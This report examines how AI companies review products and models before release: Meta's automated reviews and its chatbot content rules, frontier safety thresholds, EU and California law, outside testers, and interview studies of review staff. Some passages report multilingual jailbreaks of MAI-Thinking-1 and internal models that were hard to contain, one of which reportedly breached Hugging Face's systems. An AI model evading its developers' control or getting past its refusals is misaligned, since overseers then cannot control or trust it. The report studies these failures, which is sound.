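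Until then, the public has mainly Meta's word for the system's accuracy, and American courts and regulators have repeatedly faulted the company's statements about privacy. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay $25 billion over false statements about its data practices. The ruling is not known to concern the automated reviews, but it is a reason to want accuracy figures from outside the company.

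### Job cuts and the British regulator

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relays a New York Times report, said that most of the affected employees reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. CPO Magazine, drawing on the same reporting, said that at least 100 people either lost their jobs or moved to other ones. Protti told staff in a memo that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results.

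Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a commentary for compliance professionals, noted that the published parts of the memo refer to automation, not AI. It also suggested a more ordinary explanation for the cuts, that Meta had hired too many people early in the decade and later improved its processes enough to need fewer. That is plausible, but the affected teams seem to have been those responsible for complying with the FTC settlement, and the cuts came within months of the rollout. Meta has not said how many reviewers it had before or has now, so the share it cut is unknown.

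Meta says automation lets its experts focus on difficult cases. That benefit is smaller if the company also employs fewer experts. Cutting jobs early makes the change harder to reverse, since Meta would have to hire and train new reviewers if the audits revealed serious problems.

The FTC does not appear to have objected publicly to the automation. The clearest response came from Britain, where the Online Safety Act requires platforms to carry out "suitable and sufficient" assessments of risks to their users. A letter from charities and experts, Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), urged Ofcom to say that assessments produced mainly by automation would not normally meet that standard. According to The Guardian's *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI* (2025), Ofcom said it was considering the concerns and that each assessment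 must identify who completed, reviewed and approved it.

Ten days later, Ofcom officials said that platforms could use AI to help with risk assessments as long as people remained accountable (Figueiredo, 2025, *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge*). The rule is sensible but easy to meet on paper, because a manager can sign an AI-written assessment without examining it closely. About two-thirds of the assessments that Ofcom reviewed across the industry did not even name a responsible individual, according to techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*.

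### What Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to do

Human approval did not guarantee a good result at Meta either. In August 2025, Reuters revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages. According to Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, it defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when they built and trained the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

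The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but did not allow more explicit sexual descriptions. Other passages let chatbots produce false medical information and help users argue that one race is less intelligent than another. Global News, which republished the Reuters report, wrote that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

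Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role-play with children. It said they "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children. Meta did not comment on the rule about demeaning people because of their race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*, so it is unclear whether Meta kept it. The Office of Senator Markey complained in a letter to Meta that the company had left the rules unchanged until journalists found them.

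### Why several approvals did not stop the rules

The press reports do not cover what each department was asked to check or who wrote the passages, so any explanation of the failure is partly a guess. Some of the people who approved the 200-page document may not have read every example or agreed with it. Lawyers may have looked for illegal content, policy staff for conflicts with Meta's public positions, and engineers for rules that contractors could apply consistently. A passage could have passed all three checks without anyone asking whether a chatbot should flirt with a child.

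Several approvals offer strong protection only when they are independent. If three departments each had a 20% chance of missing a bad rule, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if each assumed that another department was responsible for child safety, or if all three accepted the same mistaken premise, the chance of all three missing it could be close to 20% or even higher.

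The way people write content rules may have added to the problem. Moderators need to know exactly where a boundary lies, so the rules often give one example just inside it and another just outside. That works for deciding which posts to remove, because a company may tolerate many unpleasant posts that it would never write itself. But a chatbot's answers are Meta's own product, so a rule that lets it say anything short of explicit sexual content is much too permissive for conversations with children, even if the boundary is clear.

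Executives may have decided to let minors use chatbots capable of romantic and sexual role-play before the document reached its approvers. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, largely ignored employees who objected. They are campaigners summarising other people's reporting, so this evidence is second-hand. If the reports are right, some staff had seen the danger, and the approvers may have felt free to decide only how far the role-play should go. Adding another department would not have helped unless it could overrule the chief executive.

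Meta's claim that the passages were an error is compatible with some of these explanations. The company could have had a policy against sexualising children and a separate set of chatbot rules that contradicted it. In that case, the approvers failed to compare the two documents. But people used the chatbot rules to build and train products, so the error was more serious than a mistake in an unused draft.

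Later checks might not have caught the fault. If contractors marked a chatbot's answers according to the standards, training would have taught it that romantic replies to children were acceptable. If testers then used the same standards to judge the finished chatbot, it would have passed. OpenAI had a similar problem with its flattering update to GPT-4o, which it trained and tested partly on user approval.

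Meta had also dispersed its Responsible AI team, which might have objected. It did so in November 2023, eight months after Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team and two months before Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji see Meta's decision as part of a pattern of removing employees who might push back. No one can know whether the team would have seen the chatbot rules or could have changed them. Meta still had a chief ethicist, who reportedly approved the rules, so having specialists on staff was not enough to stop them.

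An automated review might or might not have caught this problem. Protti says Meta's system checks products against a large library of policies and regulations. Such a system could have flagged that the chatbot rules contradicted the policy on sexualising children, and fatigue would not have affected its check of a 200-page document. But if the library contained only the chatbot rules, it would have approved a chatbot that followed them. A person with the authority to change the rules would still have had to decide that they were wrong.

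The Molly Rose Foundation (2025) wrote to Ofcom again that September, after Meta had begun to tighten its chatbot rules. It argued that a proper risk assessment would have identified the dangers that Meta was now "rushing to close", and asked Ofcom to consider an investigation. Replying to an information request in February 2026, Ofcom said it had not penalised Meta for failing to complete a children's risk assessment. It added that platforms must complete these assessments but need not submit them unless Ofcom formally asks.

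## Capability thresholds, laws and outside testers in release decisions

Frontier frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, tie the release of a company's strongest models to capability thresholds. Meta's covers only catastrophic risks, so a chatbot that flirted with children could still pass every test under it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier frameworks in 2023. Twelve developers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, have since published them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

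Under a frontier framework, testers assess what a model can do, whether or not its developers intended it, whereas older reviews started from the product's intended use.

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted the list of forbidden applications from its AI Principles. After that, the principles no longer ruled out any product because of its purpose. According to Google DeepMind's version history, Google published on the same day the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. The first version dates from May 2024, so Google did not invent the thresholds to replace the bans.

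### Four companies' thresholds

The table compares Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the second version of Meta's framework, and the first version of Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025). "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, except in Meta's framework, which covers only chemical and biological weapons.

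| Company | Risks covered | Thresholds | Who decides | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, loss of control, manipulation | Low, medium, high and critical for the first three; none yet for the other two | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | High or critical: add safeguards and retest until the rating is medium or lower, or pause |
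| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks | The "appropriate governance function" | Release only if the remaining risk is acceptable; critical levels also need a safety case |
| Meta | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Moderate or lower, high, critical | The Chief AI Officer | High: release only once safeguards cut the risk to moderate. Critical: limits on development too |
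| Amazon | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | One critical threshold for each risk | Senior leaders | No release without adequate safeguards |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Executives make the final decision at every company. Microsoft's executives receive a written recommendation with the model's ratings before and after safeguards. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer oversees the testing and approves the release. At Google, DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to the company's 2026 progress report, although Google's framework does not name who decides.

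The companies also treat small trials differently, which was the issue in the dispute over GPT-4 in India. Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. If a model is likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than those Meta has already deployed, Meta promises a preliminary assessment before trying it on a limited percentage of users.

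The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. A model reaches Microsoft's high level for biological weapons if it gives a "meaningful uplift" to, for example, someone with a science education who wants to make a known threat. Google and Meta don't set a number for the uplift either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that developers test their thresholds in substantially different ways. It also cites an earlier comparison in which no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

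The most direct test is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Suppose each group has 50 novices, and 10 succeed with the model against 5 without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, 20% against 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. The model may have made no difference or more than tripled the success rate. Executives who wanted to release the model could truthfully say the trial had not shown a meaningful uplift.

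Microsoft and Google also consider what other models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. That conclusion can be true in each case, but the least careful developer can then lower the standard for the others.

### MAI-Thinking-1 under Microsoft's framework

Microsoft first screens a model by measuring its general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, as early signs of dangerous ones. Staff do this during and after the first stage of training, after later training, and again before release. If the model shows frontier abilities, testers assess it more deeply, adding tools or extra training to bring out everything it can do, and then rate it for each risk.

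In June 2026 Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it had built from scratch. In blind comparisons, people preferred its answers in 49% of cases and those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45%, according to Microsoft AI's technical paper, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

Over 15 rounds, red teamers tried to make the model misbehave in more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting 5 to 10 turns. Independent testers found that the model reliably refused to produce some material in English but would produce it in Yoruba, Burmese and several other languages. The developers closed much of that gap with more training. The internal red teamers did not test the model's use of tools, although Microsoft later listed agentic risks among its main concerns about the model.

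These tests mostly measured whether the model would refuse harmful requests and whether attackers could get around its refusals. Microsoft's paper puts structured tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release". A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to explain it, and its refusals can fail. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded 26.8% of the time, about as often as against two Claude models. That figure covers many kinds of harm, so it does not measure how often someone could extract weapons advice.

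Microsoft's framework promises to publish a model's risk classification. Neither the paper's chapter on red teaming nor Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives one. The model's size may explain why. Microsoft requires the screening for models that fall under certain laws on frontier models, and those laws use the amount of computation in training as a test. A common estimate of that amount is

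$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. With 34.7 billion parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens, MAI-Thinking-1 comes to about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above $10^{25}$, and California and New York draw their lines at $10^{26}$. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which would have had to add more than 40% to bring the model over the EU's line.

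Microsoft may therefore have decided that the screening was not compulsory. If so, the model was exempt because too little computation went into training it, and no one first had to establish what it could do. Computation is a practical trigger for screening because it is easy to measure in advance. But as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, a fixed threshold will miss more of them.

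Microsoft still released the model in stages. It began with a private preview for selected customers and had opened a public preview by 12 August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026).

### What the law requires before release

The EU and California both require developers of the largest models to assess the risks and document what they did, but neither makes companies get a government licence before releasing a model.

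The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by fining providers or ordering them to withdraw a model.

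The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. A template for such frameworks by METR (2025) lists the four main risks as cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

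The first version of Microsoft's framework tracked three capabilities, according to the company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). In February 2026 the company added loss of control and manipulation, and its change log cites the Code and the laws of California and New York. But Microsoft is still working out how to test for either risk and how much of it to accept. Its 2026 transparency report says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". So far, the law seems to have changed Microsoft's list of risks more than its release decisions.

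Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out. It must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. Meta's framework has no threshold for manipulation.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

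Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own published threshold breaks the law. However, the company chooses the threshold and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The EU's rules for high-risk uses are much closer to the older launch reviews. They apply to systems intended for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Before selling one, a provider must manage its risks, check its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. A credit-scoring product like those that Google Cloud turned down would fall under these rules. They also partly cover the bank employee who asks a chatbot to judge a loan applicant, because a bank that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties.

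These rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, the EU regulates the abilities of the largest models more fully than most of the uses that launch reviewers first worried about.

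### Testers from outside the company

In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let government specialists test their most advanced models before release. McCann (2026), in *The New Standard*, reported that the work would involve the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and would focus on threats to national security and public safety. Natasha Crampton, who leads responsible AI at Microsoft, said only these bodies and the agencies they work with have the expertise needed for such testing.

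Government testers are worth involving because a company can hire virologists but cannot easily find out what an intelligence agency knows about a hostile state's weapons programme. However, the agreements appear to let governments advise on releases but not veto them. Microsoft describes its own as a memorandum of understanding with the American body and a collaboration agreement with the British one, and says the testers' feedback will help it strengthen its safeguards.

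Anthropic and OpenAI gave private testers internal access in the autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

METR's staff now see Anthropic's records from the inside, as bank examiners see a bank's. But examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only report what it finds.

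OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a warning published after a launch cannot influence public debate about whether to launch, though OpenAI's executives could still act on it in private.

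Embedded testers can see training, internal tools and unfinished models, unlike an outsider who receives a model a week before launch. But they depend on the company for that access. The role of Meta's privacy assessor is more secure because an FTC order requires Meta to have an assessor.

### Models at work before release

By the time a launch review begins, the developer's staff may already have used the model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. A strict review could prolong this internal use, because the company can keep using a model it cannot yet release.

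In November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

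OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The article relies on insiders, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. But neither reply, as reported, denies the problem, and an unreleased OpenAI model had already breached Hugging Face's systems that year.

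Anthropic's point about internal use depends on the kind of danger. Keeping a model inside the company does a lot to stop criminals from using it to plan an attack. It does much less to stop the model from evading its developers' control, because staff may give an internal model broad access to code and computers.

Google's framework makes a similar distinction. For misuse risks, such as help with weapons, it requires approval only for external releases, because Google considers background checks and access limits sufficient for its own staff. For models that might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research, it also requires approval for high-risk internal uses. But one of Google's thresholds is that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially beyond its past pace. Google can confirm that a model has met this threshold only after its staff have used it,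 though it sets earlier alert thresholds to give some warning.

Microsoft screens models during training, which could lead it to pause before anyone uses a finished model. Meta says it will regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and give summaries to the authorities "as appropriate".

Of the two main laws, California's covers internal use more clearly. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The public does not see these summaries, and the office does not have to approve a model before the developer's staff start using it.

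Under the EU's Code, companies should assess risks throughout a model's development. But the Act's duties generally depend on a provider placing a model on the European market, so they may never apply to a model that an American laboratory uses only internally.

### Who holds companies to their thresholds

A published threshold has a clear advantage over a case-by-case review because executives commit themselves before they know which product it will delay. It also creates a record. Google's leaders may have approved Bard without knowing that two reviewers had recommended against it. Under Microsoft's framework, the executives who approve a model must first see its ratings and the case for releasing it. Meta now also publishes its evidence, and its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes how the company decided to deploy that model and the tests behind the decision.

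OpenAI's stronger safeguards for Astra are some evidence that capability thresholds affect what companies do, although the Hugging Face breach had given OpenAI another reason to add them.

The main argument against relying on thresholds is that the companies set them and can change them. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, called for the company to stop developing a model that reached the critical level. The second allows development to continue if Meta judges the catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels". Meta calls the new version "more rigorous", and in some respects it is, since it adds loss of control to the risks it covers and requires public reports, but it loosens the rule that would have constrained the company most.

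Anthropic also weakened its earlier commitments to pause. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urges the company to reverse that change. Some revisions are reasonable, because the first thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist. Outsiders could more easily tell a reasonable revision from a retreat if companies had to explain, before testing a model, what result would stop its release.

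The institute also wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes current misuse testing as methodologically immature and often opaque, so a numerical threshold would not be enough by itself. If a company promised not to release a model that raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, a trial with 50 people in each group often could not show whether the model had reached that threshold. The company would also have to commit to running a larger trial and to delaying release if the result was unclear.

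## What studies of review staff found

Companies choose what to publish about their launch reviews, and journalists hear mostly from employees who are unhappy with the process. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also interviewed the staff who do the reviews, usually without naming them or their employers. The early studies broadly support press accounts that reviewers had little authority, while more recent ones support the companies' claim that their processes have become more formal.

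Three early studies deal most directly with these staff. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, and also drew on their own fieldwork. Most of the 17 were "ethics owners", whose jobs included responsibility for ethics across several teams. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, including engineers, lawyers and product managers. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 at industry talks, conferences and webinars. They called ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because the staff could not order changes and had to win support for each one.

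### Launch dates and metrics

The ethics staff who spoke to Ali and colleagues rarely met open hostility, but product managers controlled the time and money that any change would need, and executives set launch dates to impress investors. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when a serious recommendation could mean missing the launch date. OpenAI's staff, who had one week to test GPT-4o, described similar pressure.

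Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics. He said he had never consulted the fairness team because his company already reviewed launches and had metrics for them. He added that ethical problems "rarely surface", but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Such a company can truthfully say it reviews every launch even if its specialists see few of them.

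Specialists who do see a product may still have little effect. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure may make the problem look worse than it is, because it counts any auditor who had even one recommendation ignored.

Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said a lack of suitable metrics was one of their biggest problems. Their employers measured success by revenue, clicks or new users, but a good review often produces nothing to count, because the harm never happens. Suppose a delay would cost a company $2 million and a scandal would cost it $100 million. Delaying makes financial sense if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing the scandal. A product manager can estimate the cost of the delay fairly well, but a reviewer can rarely show whether the chance is 1% or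 5%. The calculation also leaves out any harm to the public that costs the company nothing.

Some staff got around this by describing ethical problems as product defects. Others asked what would happen if journalists found out, which worked because many companies acted only under outside pressure. After Reuters asked Meta about rules that let its chatbots flirt with children, the company removed the rules, which fits that pattern.

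When ethics staff offered engineers a way to measure fairness, the engineers wanted a pass mark. One interviewee recalled them asking, "Is it 80%? 85%?" Jen Gennai reportedly suggested the same range for Google's launches. A pass mark makes a review quicker and more consistent, but someone still has to justify the number. Metcalf and colleagues warned that checklists can create an illusion that a company has finished dealing with ethics. Staff in the later study had mixed views, because a checklist can also alert experts to a product they would otherwise never see.

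Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Microsoft's reviewers may therefore have stopped some products, despite the lack of refusals in the company's reports. This practice also means that reviewers at other companies learn mostly from public failures and seldom from prevented harms.

### Reorganisations and personal risk

Review staff who cannot give orders need to know whom to persuade. One intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses in three months, and that he could not find out what earlier staff had tried. A reorganisation can therefore weaken reviewers even if nobody loses a job, as when Google moved most of its Responsible Innovation team. The damage should be smaller where a launch requires the reviewers' sign-off, because product teams must then deal with them even if they don't know them.

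Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to show how common this was, but the answers are notable because product managers were the people ethics staff most needed to reach.

The work could also hurt careers. Of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study, 11 did it in their own time, outside their official jobs, and some volunteers struggled to get credit for it in performance reviews. Several interviewees described stress. Some had left their organisations by October 2020, though the paper does not give their reasons.

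One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company where he started the AI ethics work. He expected to find a serious problem just before a launch, without the seniority to stop the launch or any protection if he spoke up. Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. They often mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

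Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, where several of the 13 discussion groups proposed giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto that nobody could overrule. Such a veto would have let the two reviewers who reportedly opposed Bard stop it, but it would also let one mistaken employee block a good product.

### When each team reviews only its own part

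Even reviewers with real authority can miss a harm that each team thinks is another team's responsibility. Programmers build large systems from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, at universities and in open-source projects. They found that developers tended to divide responsibility the same way they divided the code. Many acknowledged possible harms but thought someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with them.

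One engineer built a translation demonstration from open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had made it. He thought the client who deployed the service was responsible for any bias in the translations. People who made the most general tools were especially likely to see them as neutral. One compared his work to making pipe-making equipment, which a customer might use to produce gun barrels.

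A general-purpose model can be used in many kinds of products, so its developers can say that they don't know what every product will do with it. A product team can say that the model has already passed a review. Both may be right, yet nobody may have tested the model in that product. Suppose a model gives diet advice that is reasonable for most adults, and a product team uses it in a friendly companion app for teenagers. The model's reviewers may not have considered a teenager who asks about dieting every night, and the app's reviewers may assume that someone has already checked the advice.

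*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also describes risks that arise when several suppliers' technologies interact and that may appear only in use. Agents make such interactions more common because they combine a model with tools and other software.

Rare failures are also easy to overlook when many products share a model. Suppose 200 products each handle 50,000 prompts a day, and the model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000. Each product would give about one dangerous answer every two days, which its team could easily dismiss as a stray error. Together the products would give 100 a day, but only someone who collected reports from every team would know.

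Large companies can close some of these gaps. Widder and Nafus focused mainly on developers who work at a distance from the final user, whereas Google builds both models and products and now assesses them at separate levels. Microsoft's central reviewers can recognise a fault they have seen in another product. However, *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that accountability can also be lost within one organisation when several teams and levels of management share it. Meta's chatbot rules, which several departments approved, are a plausible example.

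Widder and Nafus suggest three responses. A company could keep the division of labour but state exactly which team is responsible for what, and have each team add what it knows to a shared model card. It could also strengthen the links between teams and companies, for example by writing duties into contracts and encouraging customers to ask harder questions. The most radical response is to stop building modules for every possible use and develop each system with the people it will affect.

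The last option would mean giving up general-purpose models, so these four companies are unlikely to take it. The first is much easier, but a shared card is useful only if people who understand the system fill it in. Some teams in the study gave this kind of paperwork to contractors, and one team had a contractor write its first model card.

### Studies since generative models arrived

Widder and Nafus finished their interviews before ChatGPT appeared, as did the researchers in the two earliest studies. The broadest account of changes since then is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies it covers, individual advocates often improvised responsible AI work. From 2023, researchers more often found specialised jobs, established fairness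 tests and standard documents.

The researcher Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of a change in attitudes than comparing two different groups, but it does not show that companies made different decisions.

Review processes have become more formal since Ali and colleagues' study. Only a small minority of their interviewees described compulsory impact assessments and a committee for "sensitive uses", an arrangement much like Microsoft's. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in 2019 hoped for compulsory reviews before companies released new features. By 2026, Google and Microsoft both said they had such reviews for generative AI.

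The pressure to launch seems to have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint still appears in papers from 2024 and 2025. That count covers papers, not companies, and researchers who ask about obstacles will usually hear about some. Even so, the complaint is hard to dismiss because so many separate groups of staff have made it over six years.

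Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and forms that satisfy regulators but barely affect its decisions. This can happen even as the number of reviews rises.

Most of the 161 studies concerned older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative models. The limited research on generative models suggests that some old problems have become harder. Practitioners struggle to define a fair answer when a model can produce almost any response, and user researchers and policy staff find generative systems more opaque than classifiers.

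*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is a study of generative model testing based on 17 interviews in China with red teamers, content moderators, product managers and others. Like earlier studies, it found resistance and inertia inside organisations. It also found that some subtle risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release, which supports the companies' case for staged launches and continued monitoring. But only six participants worked on these risks inside technology companies, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year, so their experience may differ greatly from that of a senior reviewer at Google.

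*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes a study of just four practitioners, all at or working with the same e-commerce platform. One manages the rules for red teaming and reports to the company's leaders, another decides which risks the testers should look for, and a third rates the severity of reported failures. These are the specialised jobs that Deng and colleagues describe. Dividing the review this way could lead reviewers to assume, as developers do, that a colleague has covered the rest.

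Neither paper focuses on agents. Public accounts of how reviewers handle those still come mainly from companies such as Microsoft.

### Small samples and missing outcomes

Most of these researchers do not name their interviewees' employers, so outsiders cannot tell whether any interviewee worked on Bard, Bing or the other launches that journalists investigated. The same few companies may also appear in several studies. One of Ali's co-authors worked at Google, and five of the nine people who wrote the 2026 review worked at Microsoft, though neither paper is flattering to the industry.

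Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Frustrated staff may have been more willing to talk, which would make the companies look worse than they are. But many people declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and some of them may have had the most damaging stories.

Percentages from such samples are very rough. In Rakova and colleagues' study, 42% of interviewees volunteered their time. Even if the researchers had chosen the 26 people at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 61%. But they found interviewees through recommendations and existing contacts, so the true figure could lie outside that range.

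The largest gap in this research is whether reviews reduce harm. Interviews can establish that a manager ignored a warning, but not what would have happened if the manager had listened. Only two of the 161 papers included a controlled experiment. Comparing products that had a thorough review with those that did not could mislead, because reviewers spend the most time on the riskiest products. Those products might cause more incidents even if the reviews prevented many.

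A company could get a fairer answer by choosing some low-risk launches at random for a fuller review and comparing how many incidents followed in each group. If 1% of launches normally caused an incident and the fuller review halved that rate, the company would need about 4,700 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 2,500 generative releases a year, Microsoft would need almost four years, even if every release were suitable. Meta might need only one year because it carries out tens of thousands of reviews annually.
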